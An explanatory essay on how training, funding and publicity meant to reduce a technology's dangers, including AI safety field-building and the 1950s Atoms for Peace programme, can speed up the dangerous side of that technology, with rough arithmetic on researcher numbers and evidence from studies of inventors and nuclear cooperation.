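# How training and publicity meant to make a technology safer can speed up its dangerous side

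## The concern, and how it differs from leaking a secret

Field-building is work that enlarges a research field through training, funding, events, career advice or publicity, rather than by doing the research itself. Governments, charities and universities use it when they think too few people work on a problem, as is often the case with the safety of a dangerous technology. But safety specialists need to know much the same things as specialists in the dangerous technology itself. Suppose a charity runs a free ten-week course in machine learning for people who want to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Some graduates go into safety research. Others take jobs at the companies that train the most powerful AI models, and help make those models more powerful. The charity has leaked nothing, since every lesson came from published papers and textbooks. Still, the research that worried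 the charity may now have more skilled people in it than it would have had without the course.

The researcher Michael Aird raises this concern in *Types of downside risks of longtermism-relevant policy, field-building, and comms work*, quick notes he shared with fellows of the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative, a group for people starting to work on threats to humanity's survival. (Longtermism is the view that our effects on the far future matter a great deal morally.) One of the risks he lists is "Advancing some risky R&D areas" by means other than spreading dangerous information ("via things other than infohazards"). His examples of risky areas are "some AI hardware things" and some biotechnology. He says such work could advance them by providing better resources for learning the practical skills a field requires, or by "making some areas seem more exciting". He lists information hazards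 separately, so he evidently considers them a different problem.

Aird wrote little else on the point. He describes the notes as mostly a collection of ideas already in circulation, and he doesn't argue for any of them. He states the claim well but gives no evidence for it. He names no course that sped up a dangerous field and doesn't estimate how often this happens. He doesn't want people to stop this work. He expects policy work to grow over time, and offers the list so that people can fix the downsides of projects that are good overall.

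### What passes to whom

The usual vocabulary for dangerous information comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He then classifies these hazards by the kind of information that spreads. It can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, or just an idea, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs.

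An attention hazard arises when someone raises a risk by drawing notice to a potent idea, even one that is already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and must find out which would work best, so anyone who points to the promising ones shortens the search. If a country's experts talk constantly about defending against viral attacks, an adversary may conclude that viruses would work better than explosives. The better the experts are at finding the country's real weak points, the more useful their conclusions are to the adversary. Silence does not reliably prevent this, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable.

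Smallpox illustrates how field-building differs from disclosure and attention hazards. Publishing the virus's genome is disclosure, and it happened before anyone could cheaply print DNA to order. Telling the world that the published genome is the thing to fear creates an attention hazard. If a government worried about smallpox instead paid for two hundred extra doctorates in virology, it would produce two hundred people who can handle and modify viruses, and who would be choosing employers and research topics for the next forty years. It would do this without publishing a sequence or drawing attention to a weapon.

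| | What passes, and to whom | Who acts on it | Would withholding a document help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A sequence, design or method, to anyone able to use it | Someone who had the intention or the skill but lacked the detail | Yes, unless the same detail is already public |
| Attention | The news that a public idea is powerful, to people who had overlooked it | Someone looking for a powerful option | Partly: a quieter report helps, but the idea stays public and visible secrecy can advertise it |
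| Field-building | Skill, contacts, money and enthusiasm, to newcomers | Graduates, most of them well-meaning, and whoever later hires or funds them | Hardly: the material is in textbooks already, so what matters is whom to train, in what, and for which jobs |

The table also shows why secrecy gives so little protection here. A biosecurity course can have every slide vetted for dangerous detail and still train a technician who later joins a weapons programme. An organiser can also try to reduce the risk without secrecy, for example by teaching a narrower skill or choosing a different audience. Bostrom makes a similar point about information hazards in general, which he says can be mitigated without bans or censorship, for instance by investing less in discovering and spreading certain kinds of knowledge.

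Whether field-building or disclosure matters more depends on what the dangerous side of a field lacks. Training is the greater danger when the methods are public but few people can carry them out, while disclosure is the greater danger when there are plenty of able people who lack one crucial method. In an essay on managing dangerous biological information, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish argue that as DNA synthesis and laboratory automation improve, the bottleneck to making a harmful agent is increasingly knowledge and information rather than applied skill. If they are right, training matters less for biological weapons than it once did. However, their argument depends on the automation of laboratory work, so it does not apply to a field where employers still compete for experienced people.

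Bostrom's typology covers this harm, though not this cause of it. He defines a development hazard as progress in some field of knowledge that leads to stronger technological, organisational or economic capabilities, which then have bad consequences, whether or not any particular enemy or rival is involved. His example is physics before the Second World War. The physicists who worked out quantum and particle theory had no weapon in mind, but they laid the theoretical foundations of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. He adds that economic growth influences all the areas he worries about, and that it tends to bring more research funding, better infrastructure and a more educated workforce. Field-building deliberately supplies the same things to one chosen field. In Bostrom's terms, the concern is that someone trying to reduce a development hazard ends up increasing it.

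The border with attention hazards is less clean than the table makes it look, because an exciting description of a field is itself a way of drawing attention. Bostrom suggests the amount of "buzz" around an idea as one index of how much mileage is left in it, and buzz is exactly what a recruiter tries to create. Crawford and colleagues read his category broadly enough to take in cases where useful ideas, in the hands of smart people, eventually lead to catastrophe once they have had enough attention and funding. Their best example is the fear about the pace of investment in AI. On that reading Aird's second route is simply an attention hazard, and his two entries overlap. (He has a further entry, about drawing more "attention/players" to a topic, which overlaps with both.)

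A public lecture on why some technology will shape the century could have two effects. One listener might go home and start building the most dangerous thing the lecturer mentioned, which is the attention hazard. Fifty others might change their degree, giving the field fifty more professionals in ten years. The lecturer could prevent the first effect by leaving out the dangerous example, but the lecture would be just as inspiring and would still draw the fifty into the field. Conversely, Bostrom describes able researchers who avoid a topic because cranks have made it disreputable, so it goes undeveloped. A campaign to make a neglected field respectable removes that barrier for everyone, including people with no interest in safety.

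### When faster progress is the harm

The concern arises because knowledge for protection often cannot be separated from knowledge for harm. A technology, finding or skill is called dual-use when people can use it both to protect and to harm. Bostrom's example is biotechnology, which provides badly needed ways to fight disease. But machines for synthesising DNA are becoming better and easier to get, and the genomes of Ebola and the 1918 influenza are in public databases. People are dual-use in a more awkward way than machines. A trained person can move between the protective and dangerous sides of a field by changing jobs, for ordinary reasons such as salary or curiosity, without deciding to do harm.

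The policy that field-builders are implicitly trying to follow also has a name. Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones; Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a paper that Bostrom published in 2002. The fullest treatment comes from Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*. They start from climate policy, where the advancement of low-emission technologies has shown that the relative timing of inventions can curb a harm. They propose doing the same elsewhere: delay or halt technologies that increase a risk, and give preference to defensive technologies, safety technologies and low-risk substitutes. The policy has two requirements. Somebody must be able to foresee or identify which technologies raise the risk, and somebody must be able to change the order in which they arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues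 find that both are sometimes possible, and they present the approach as one lens among several rather than a replacement for wider governance. (The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), makes the same argument under a new name.)

The idea is much older than the phrase. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg points to the Mohists, followers of the thinker Mo Zi in China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours, developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare, and helped cities under siege, all to make aggression impractical. An attacker who learned how the Mohists defended a wall presumably also learned something about how to take one.

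The policy concerns the relative progress of protective and dangerous work, so a course has not failed just because some of its graduates go into dangerous research. If it advanced the protective side more, the world is safer on balance. The policy also requires control over timing, which looks hard for field-builders. A government can fund vaccines and decline to fund some other line of research, but a course organiser cannot tell graduates where to work in five years.

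The concern also assumes that faster progress in the field does harm, which is not true of most fields. If a programme to train dental-safety inspectors accidentally produced more dentists, nobody would worry. Bostrom uses military research to argue that speed alone can do harm. Suppose that a leading country can keep its weapons secret for only about one generation of technology before rivals copy them. Inventing new generations faster does not widen its lead, but it brings both sides sooner to a level at which wars are more destructive. Safety training could go wrong in the same way. If a field's new people split between protective and dangerous work in roughly fixed proportions, a bigger field reaches the dangerous technology sooner, and the margin of protection may be no wider when it does.

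Elias Schmied's *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (June 2026) applies Aird's worry to AI and acknowledges that assumption. The relevant item of its eight is "capabilities externalities", side effects of safety work that make AI systems more powerful. Schmied writes that they can come directly from technical research or "via talent pipelines, funding, or raising awareness", and that they could accelerate AI progress, "which many think is bad". The direct route is a separate matter, involving methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers), which some critics say have made AI more capable as well as better behaved. Pipelines, funding and awareness are field-building. The case Schmied calls the most infamous is that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI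 and Anthropic.

Like Aird, he lists the worry without trying to measure it. He gives a "maybe 60%" chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far, and says he does not hold that figure firmly. It covers all eight items, from political polarisation to the possible mistreatment of AI systems, so it is not an estimate of how much harm talent pipelines do.

Plenty of people reject the assumption that speed is harmful. Jamie Harris, commenting on Schmied's list, raised the possibility that AI will be very beneficial and that its dangers are unreal or easy to overcome. In that case, safety work may have done harm by slowing AI down, making its benefits less likely ever to arrive, and drawing talent and money away from better uses. Schmied answered that a delay is unimportant from a longtermist perspective, that permanent stagnation is unlikely, and that the diverted talent is a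 real loss but probably not a major one. Harris accepted that his points matter less to a strict longtermist, but thought the harm might still be significant. They disagree largely about how much a delay matters to people alive now who would have benefited. Anyone who gives that a lot of weight will see the course graduate who joins an AI company as a small gain.

Economists have a broader version of the objection. *When technology goes bad*, an article in the innovation research newsletter New Things Under the Sun, starts from the position that innovation has historically been pretty good for humanity, that better technology is the main source of long-run gains in living standards, and that research and development has generally brought large benefits. Bostrom also accepts that the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of knowledge may be so large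 that society under-invests in it even after counting every hazard.

Research as a whole has been an excellent investment, though particular kinds, such as research that makes pathogens more transmissible, could still be terrible ones. Given that overall record, anyone who objects to a training programme because its graduates speed up a line of research has the burden of explaining why that line in particular should go slower. For AI, the usual reason is that methods for making powerful systems safe have to be ready before the systems are, and every extra capabilities researcher leaves a little less time to develop those methods.

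## How extra people and attention speed a field up

We can roughly estimate how much sooner a dangerous technology arrives because of one extra capabilities researcher. A course or a publicity campaign changes who enters a field, and some of the entrants are extra, meaning they would not have entered without it. Some of these extra people do the dangerous kind of work, which speeds that work up. The effect usually shrinks at each step, so a programme with hundreds of graduates may move the technology's arrival by anything from minutes to years.

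### From a course to a date

Organisers like to report how many of their graduates work in the field. This overstates their influence, because some of those graduates were heading there already. The more useful number is:

**extra entrants = number trained × (share who enter with the programme − share who would have entered anyway)**

Suppose a course trains 300 people, and 150 of them end up working in AI, but 90 would have done so without the course. The course has then added 60 people to the field, not 150. If half of those 60 work on capabilities, the course has added 30 capabilities researchers.

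That last step assumes that the course had no effect on the 90 people who were coming anyway, which may be wrong. Perhaps all 90 would have gone into capabilities research because they had never heard a good argument for doing anything else, and the course turned half of them towards safety. In that case 75 of its graduates work on capabilities, 15 fewer than if the course had never existed. It is safer to apply the formula directly to dangerous work, comparing the share of people who end up doing it with and without the programme. Nobody observes the share without the programme, but an organiser can estimate it by asking applicants about their plans or keeping track of people who narrowly missed a place.

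To get from people to pace, economists mostly use an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

Here *A* is the level of the technology, so the left side is its growth rate. *I* is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and *θ* is a constant. If *β* is positive, ideas get harder to find as the technology improves. The exponent *λ* describes how progress changes when more people work at the same time. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If *λ* is below 1, they make less than twice as much, because they duplicate each other's work or because the later recruits are less able.

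If the number of researchers stays constant, the time needed to get from one level of technology to a higher one is proportional to 1/*I*^*λ*, whatever the value of *β*. Adding *n* people to a field of *I* people multiplies that time by (*I*/(*I* + *n*))^*λ*. With *λ* = 0.5, adding 30 people to a field of 1,000 raises the pace by about 1.5% (the square root of 1.03 is 1.0149), so ten years of progress arrive about 54 days sooner. In a field of 100,000, the same 30 people save about half a day.

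| People already in the field | Rise in pace from 30 more (*λ* = 0.5) | Ten years of progress arrive sooner by (*λ* = 0.5) | The same, with *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 15 months | 28 months |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 54 days | 106 days |
| 10,000 | 0.15% | 5 days | 11 days |
| 100,000 | 0.015% | half a day | 1 day |

The exponent of 0.5 is only an illustration, and economists do not agree on the true value. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) mostly use 1, try 3/4 as a check, and say that there is no consensus. They also suspect that the exponent is lower in the short run, since doubling a field within a year would cause more duplication than doubling it gradually. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs. They add that, with real data, often no measure of research input fits significantly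 better than assuming *λ* = 0, which would mean that the number of researchers has no effect. This probably reflects bad data more than useless researchers, but it means that the figures in the table are useful for little beyond orders of magnitude.

The other assumptions matter at least as much. The 54-day figure assumes that all 30 people start at once, are as productive as the average researcher, and stay for all ten years. If they leave after two years, the gain is 11 days. The figure also assumes that the rest of the field stays the same size. If the field doubles every two years instead, the 30 people's share of it falls from 3% to less than 0.1%, and the gain shrinks to about 5 days. Erdil and colleagues point out that progress in software may also depend on the computing power available for experiments. If so, extra staff who have to wait for machines add less than the formula implies.

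A maturing field needs ever more people just to keep its pace. Bloom and colleagues' best example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The rate held steady for nearly half a century, but the research effort behind it grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by the same factor. A group of recruits large enough to make a real difference to chip-making in 1971 would hardly have been noticeable in 2014. Yet without the extra recruits, the doubling would have slowed down long before. So a training scheme can matter even in a field that never visibly speeds up, by keeping it from slowing down.

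### Do exposure and expertise create new researchers?

Training and publicity add people to a field only if those people would not have entered it anyway. The best evidence that exposure changes careers comes from *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017), which linked American patent records from 1996 to 2014 with tax returns to trace the childhoods of 1.2 million inventors. Children who grew up around inventors were more likely to become inventors, and they tended to invent the same kind of thing. Among people living in Boston as adults, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, while those who grew up in Minneapolis, which has many medical device makers, were especially likely to patent in medical devices. The pattern held even across 445 narrow classes of technology. For example, a child whose parent held a patent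 in amplifiers was much more likely to patent in amplifiers than in antennas.

This precision makes the result convincing, because inherited talent and good schools might produce more inventors in general but don't explain a leaning towards amplifiers. The effect also depended on sex, with girls influenced by the women inventors in their area but not by the men. Bell and colleagues then looked at children whose families moved, to find out whether exposure changes the number of inventors as well as their specialities. Children who moved to a more inventive area at a younger age were more likely to become inventors. The team estimates that about 75% of the correlation between local patenting and children's later inventing is causal, and that moving a child from an area like New Orleans to one like Austin raises the chance of becoming an inventor by 37%. This assumes that families who move early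 don't differ, in ways that matter for inventing, from families who move late.

The finding is encouraging and slightly alarming for field-builders, because it suggests that many capable people stay out of a field only because they never met anyone in it. Bell and colleagues calculate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the rate of white men from well-off families. But a childhood among engineers provides far more exposure than a ten-week course for adults, and Bell and colleagues say their results don't give direct guidance on specific policies, so the 37% should not go into the formula as the effect of a summer school.

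The emigration of Jewish scientists from Nazi Germany, though unplanned, is a closer match to adult field-building. In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including professors, and some of the dismissed scientists went to the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, counted 26 chemistry professors and lecturers among them. They compared 60 classes of technology in which these émigrés held patents with 106 classes in which only other German chemists did. In the émigré classes, patents by American inventors rose from an average of 149 a year to 287 after 1933. In the other classes they rose from 218 to 249. After adjusting for the age of each class, foreign patenting and some other factors, Moser and colleagues estimated that the émigrés increased American patenting in their classes by 31%, excluding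 their own patents.

To check whether the émigrés had simply picked fields that were about to take off, Moser and colleagues looked at the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had no reason to think about American prospects. The increase was then 71%, which suggests that the émigrés had, if anything, entered weaker fields. When the researchers allowed each patent class its own pre-existing trend, however, the estimates became much less precise, and many of the yearly effects were no longer statistically significant.

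How the increase came about matters more here than its size. It came from new people, not from American chemists already in these fields becoming more productive. Most of the newcomers had never patented in any of the 166 classes, so the émigrés were drawing in new inventors, not just moving existing ones around within chemistry. Their collaborators, and their collaborators' collaborators, went on patenting in the same fields for decades. The arithmetic above holds the number at 30 people for ten years, so it would leave out both effects.

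Still, 26 chemists are unlikely to have caused the whole effect. The 31% comes from an estimate of about 75 extra patents per class per year, or some 4,500 a year across 60 classes. That is a lot for 26 people to inspire, even allowing for patents that appear in more than one class. Moser and colleagues point out that younger German chemists, not yet professors, were active in the same fields, so the professors were probably part of a much larger migration that contributed to the effect. The professors were also accomplished researchers who brought knowledge the Americans lacked, including tacit knowledge that can't be learned from written instructions, so graduates of an introductory course would not have the same effect.

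Money alone does not draw scientists far from their usual work, according to research by Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, using data from the National Institutes of Health, the American government's funder of medical research. As he explains in LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), the agency sometimes sets aside roughly $2–3 million for projects on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers compared the scientists who applied for this money with those who applied elsewhere, to see how far people would move from their usual work to get it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) concludes that it takes a substantial amount of expected funding to get a scientist to work on even a marginally different topic. The abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018), says that a change of one standard deviation,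 "a qualitatively small difference", needed four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract omits this figure, so it is best treated as provisional.

If established scientists are this hard to move, then the people whose direction a field-builder can cheaply change are those who haven't chosen one yet. That makes training a powerful tool for a neglected field. It also means that a mistake lasts, because someone who has spent five years becoming good at the dangerous side of a subject will be expensive to tempt back. (Myers found one consolation for funders, which is that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, by enough to more than cover the extra cost.)

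### Promises, warnings and money

Trained researchers still need someone to employ them, and sociologists of technology have long had an account of where the money comes from. Harro van Lente, a Dutch sociologist, argued in *Promising Technology* (1993) that a promise about a technology starts as one group's claim about what might be possible, and becomes something everyone is expected to deliver when funders and competing firms begin to repeat it. A firm that doubts the promise may then invest anyway for fear of being left behind. Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente brought this line of work together in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), arguing that expectations attract interest and investment, give researchers a reason to coordinate, and make the work look legitimate to outsiders.

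Moore's Law began as an observation about chips, but Bloom and colleagues note that the doubling it described later became a target for research programmes. The industry chose to increase its research 18-fold, partly because each company expected the others to keep up.

A field speeds up most when its funding and its supply of qualified people grow together. If a course doubles the number of qualified applicants while the number of jobs stays fixed, most of the newcomers displace someone. If investors double the field's budget while the number of qualified people stays fixed, much of the money goes into higher salaries, which is why Erdil and colleagues warn that doubling spending may not necessarily double research. A campaign that describes a technology as the most important of the century while offering free courses in it brings in both money and qualified people.

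Hype can also backfire. Borup and colleagues stress that promises often end in disappointment, and researchers who have let their funders down may find it harder to raise money than if they had promised less. Publicity therefore doesn't always bring a technology closer, because a burst of work may be followed by years of neglect, and it is hard to know in advance which will matter more.

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel thinks that warnings about a technology often have the same effect as promises about it. In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts promoters' inflated claims about a technology and turns them into threats. His targets include critics of social media who say that the platforms can steer people's behaviour at will. These critics believe they are attacking the companies, but their claim is more or less what the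 companies tell advertisers, and the evidence for it is weak.

Vinsel argues from examples and does not measure whether such criticism brings in money. His main complaint, unlike Aird's, is that criti-hype distracts people from the duller problems that technologies really cause. But his argument explains how a warning could draw people to the technology it warns about. A warning that a technology could give its owner control over everyone else is alarming to people who expect somebody else to own it, but it gives anyone who thinks they could be the owner a reason to invest. Investors may even find a critic's warning more persuasive than a company's advertising, because they discount what a company says about its own product and the critic isn't selling anything.

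Even an accurate warning can be an attention hazard. But if the danger is real, the warning may also lead to precautions that are worth the extra attention, whereas a warning about an imaginary power only draws attention.

### A small part of a large field

People who work on AI safety respond that even someone who tried full-time to push AI forward would be a tiny part of a huge effort, whereas a safety researcher is a much larger part of a small one. A safety researcher's accidental contribution to capabilities must be smaller still. They conclude that the accidental harm can hardly outweigh the good unless the safety work is achieving very little, which would be a simpler reason to give it up.

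If a field's rate of progress grows with the square root of its number of researchers (an exponent of 0.5), one extra person working for ten years in a field of 100,000 brings its progress forward by about 26 minutes. In a field of 1,000, one extra person brings it forward by nearly two days, a hundred times as much. If a day gained in safety were worth the same as a day gained in capabilities, which is a large assumption, it would take around a hundred extra capabilities researchers to cancel the good done by one extra safety researcher.

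But this only works while the dangerous field is much bigger than the protective one. In a field of 100 people, 30 recruits bring ten years of progress forward by more than a year. Dangerous fields all start small, and a warning or training scheme should come early, so a good one reaches the field while it is still small. Sandberg adds that the first investigations of a new area often yield a lot of knowledge and later ones yield less for more work, so extra investment speeds up research more in a young field. But he also describes technologies that need a lot of investment before they show any progress, and a few dozen early recruits to one of those might achieve nothing. Someone deciding whether to run a course usually can't tell which kind of field it is.

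It isn't always clear how big the field is, either. Erdil and colleagues give the example of computer chess, where one could count the people who work on the leading chess programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a new field the two counts can differ enormously. In AI, thirty graduates are a tiny fraction of everyone who works on machine learning, but if they all join the few teams trying out a new way of training the largest models, the right comparison is with those teams.

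The calculation also assumes that the extra people are average. If those who worry about AI are right, they understood something about where the technology was going that most specialists had missed, and people with that insight could advance the field by more than their number suggests. The émigré chemists show that a few well-placed people can change a field by attracting others to it. But this isn't automatic. In classes where the émigrés held only a single patent, Moser and colleagues found about 17 extra American patents a year, too few to tell apart from chance.

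Finally, small effects add up. If fifty organisers each send 30 extra people into a field of 100,000, together they add 1,500 people and bring ten years of progress forward by about 27 days. Each programme makes almost no difference by itself, but a funder who supports all fifty has helped cause the full 27-day speed-up.

### Someone else would have done it

The other common reply is that the extra people are replaceable. If a graduate of the safety course had not taken the job at the AI company, the company would have hired the next person on its list, so the effect is the difference between the two candidates, which may be tiny. If employers would have filled 80% of the 30 posts with equally good people from outside the field, only 6 people are added, and the 54 days become about 11.

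Some evidence suggests that this kind of displacement happens. In a study described by Moser and colleagues, George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that after Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States, American mathematicians in the émigrés' fields published less than those in other fields. This was possibly because everyone was competing for journal pages and other resources that could not grow quickly. In American chemistry, by contrast, more inventors entered. Room to expand is a plausible part of the explanation, since a newcomer to a field with a fixed number of places mostly takes somebody else's. But the two cases also differ in other respects, and Borjas and Doran looked only at mathematicians who were already established.

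Frontier AI companies, like any employers growing as fast as they can find staff, have no fixed number of posts, so another good applicant means another hire. Even in an ordinary labour market, extra applicants lead to some extra hiring as well as some displacement, because people become cheaper to employ. If a displaced candidate takes a job at a rival company in the same field, the field has still gained a person.

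People are least replaceable in small new fields, where there may be no other candidate for a post. Specialists in neighbouring subjects could step in, but Myers's results suggest that they would need a lot of money to do so. Early entrants to a new field also often create their own posts. If the founder of a company or laboratory had stayed away, there would have been no vacancy for anyone else to fill.

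A broader version of the objection, about technologies rather than jobs, is that anything that can be invented eventually will be, so it makes no difference who trains whom. Bostrom has called a careful form of this claim the technology completion conjecture. According to the conjecture, as long as research does not effectively stop, humanity will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg takes the conjecture seriously but thinks that the order and timing of inventions remain open. Charles Babbage designed his second Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator, in the late 1840s. The workshops of his day could probably have made the parts, but nobody built its calculating section until 1991. A lack of people and money can delay an invention for a very long time, and field-building provides both. The worry is that field-building will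 bring a technology before the protection against it, even if the technology would have come eventually anyway.

The replaceability argument applies to both sides. If an AI company would have found another engineer anyway, a safety organisation might have found another researcher too, so the course did less good as well as less harm. A programme's defenders can't count graduates who joined AI companies only partly and those who joined safety organisations in full, unless they can show that safety posts are harder to fill. In a neglected field they sometimes are, because few qualified people want the work. But organisers would have to check this against their own applicants, and the claim will become less true each year if the field succeeds in attracting people.

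## Atoms for Peace: nuclear training offered to reduce nuclear danger

In the 1950s the American government offered to teach other countries' scientists to work with reactors and radioactive materials, as part of a plan to make nuclear war less likely. President Dwight Eisenhower announced the plan to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953 in his *Atoms for Peace Speech*. According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993), the plan was for countries with nuclear weapons to give uranium and other material to a new International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which would share it with other countries for peaceful uses.

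Eisenhower was chiefly concerned about the arms race. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device four months earlier, and neither side could build bombs with material given to the agency. The commentary in Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower* adds that he wanted to free money for domestic programmes and to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. That last aim fits awkwardly with a plan to shrink two arsenals by sending nuclear material and skills to countries that had neither. Eisenhower answered with a version of the replaceability argument, telling the Assembly that the knowledge several countries then had would eventually reach others anyway, possibly all of them.

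Nobody could plead ignorance of the overlap between power and weapons. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, quotes an American government report of 1946, which had concluded that atomic weapons and peaceful atomic energy required the same industry and the same technology. (Proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to countries that lack them.)

The publicity was mostly about the benefits. American officials sent travelling exhibitions abroad on the atom's uses in medicine, farming and electricity generation, and in 1957 Walt Disney's studio released an educational film called *Our Friend the Atom*. Governments heard a similar pitch, with the added attraction that a reactor would make them look modern. The campaign encouraged students to become nuclear scientists and gave their governments a reason to employ them, both of which speed up a field.

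### What the programme supplied

The plan for a large international stock of nuclear material largely failed, and the United States instead gave most of its help under agreements with individual countries. Foreign scientists took courses at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, which opened an international school for them in 1955. That year, the United Nations held a conference in Geneva where scientists from both sides of the Cold War presented work that their governments had kept secret until recently. American companies and agencies also exported small research reactors and fuel for them.

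Atoms for Peace is a messy test of the worry about field-building, because it combined training with disclosure and with equipment.

| What was supplied | Kind of help | What a weapons programme could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Courses and placements at laboratories | Field-building | People able to run reactors and handle radioactive material |
| Exhibitions, films and speeches | Field-building | More students, and political support for a nuclear budget |
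| Newly declassified papers | Disclosure | Methods, including the chemistry of extracting plutonium |
| Research reactors, fuel and heavy water | Equipment | Plutonium, or practice in producing it |

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Reactors make plutonium as a by-product, but it stays mixed into the used fuel until a chemical plant separates it, a step called reprocessing. Enrichment raises the proportion of the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Both processes also have civilian uses, since recovered plutonium can fuel reactors and most power reactors run on slightly enriched uranium.

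These kinds of help depended on each other, so the credit for a country's bomb can't be divided neatly among them. A reactor is useless without people who can run it, and people who studied reactors in Chicago lose their skill if they go home to a country without one. Training might have contributed almost nothing to a weapons programme in a country with no equipment, but a great deal in a country that received a reactor in the same year.

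### The Indian trainees

India already had a nuclear programme when Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace in 1953. The physicist Homi Bhabha had been building up nuclear research there since the 1940s, and the government had set up an Atomic Energy Commission in 1948. In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to provide a large research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to slow its neutrons. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the suppliers did not insist on inspections. The reactor, named CIRUS, started up in 1960, and India finished a plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel a few years later. In May 1974 Indian scientists used that plutonium to set off a nuclear explosion, which the government called peaceful.

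Histories of the programme usually put the number of Indians who trained at American nuclear facilities between 1955 and 1974 at about 1,100. Others trained in Canada. That is a lot of people for a young field in a poor country, but it is a bad measure of what training contributed to the explosion, because the team that designed and built the device apparently had no more than about 75 scientists and engineers. Even if all of them had trained in the United States, more than nine in ten of the trainees would not have worked on the device.

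Several of the leading figures owed little to Atoms for Peace. Raja Ramanna, who directed the work on the device, earned his doctorate in London in the 1940s. Homi Sethna, who oversaw construction of the plutonium plant, studied in Michigan in the same decade. Rajagopala Chidambaram, who worked on the physics of the explosion, earned his doctorate in India. The best example of a link is P. K. Iyengar, another project leader, who worked in the 1950s at Chalk River, the Canadian laboratory where the CIRUS design originated.

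Foreign training probably helped more with the stages before the device, such as running the reactor, handling its used fuel and staffing the laboratories from which Ramanna could pick his team. These jobs needed far more people, and much of the work depended on tacit knowledge. But the formula in the previous section counts only extra entrants, and not all of these people were extra. Bhabha's organisation opened its own training school in 1957 and could presumably have taught many of them at home, though more slowly and with fewer experienced teachers.

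As well as providing skills, India's civil programme helped it build a bomb by giving it a peaceful reason to extract plutonium. Miller points out that India, Pakistan and South Africa all used their energy programmes to justify building the plants that later produced material for their bombs. A country with no reactors would have found it much harder to explain why it wanted to extract plutonium.

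Atoms for Peace helped India build a nuclear explosive. Its most direct contribution was the reactor and heavy water used to make the plutonium. The training very likely saved time, but nobody can say whether it saved one year or five.

### What the statistics show

Political scientists have studied whether India was typical. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. He reports the same pattern for help that most people regard as harmless, such as training nuclear scientists, and supports this with short case studies of India and Pakistan. He concludes that no form of nuclear assistance is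 free of proliferation risk.

This is the most direct statistical support there is for the worry about training. But the number of agreements is only a rough measure of the cooperation that followed. A promise between two governments to cooperate counts as one agreement whether it led to five visiting students or a reactor. Miller notes that more than twenty of the countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. Some agreements may have been little more than diplomatic courtesies, while others brought hundreds of people to foreign laboratories.

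Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme for its members, which earlier research had left out. This programme is closer to field-building than a reactor sale is, and more widely available than help from any single government. By Miller's summary, countries were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons if they received IAEA aid related to the fuel cycle, meaning the processes that produce reactor fuel and deal with it after use. It makes sense that the subject of the aid would matter, since a course on handling plutonium might bring someone much closer to a bomb than a course on treating cancer with radiation would.

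Four critics replied to Fuhrmann's article in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, has his own account of the danger, which concerns transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or a bomb design. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) contrast this work on "sensitive" transfers with Fuhrmann's work on peaceful agreements. If sensitive transfers account for most of the risk, a government could go on training foreign physicists fairly safely as long as it refused to sell their countries a reprocessing plant. If Fuhrmann is right, that refusal would reduce the risk but not remove it.

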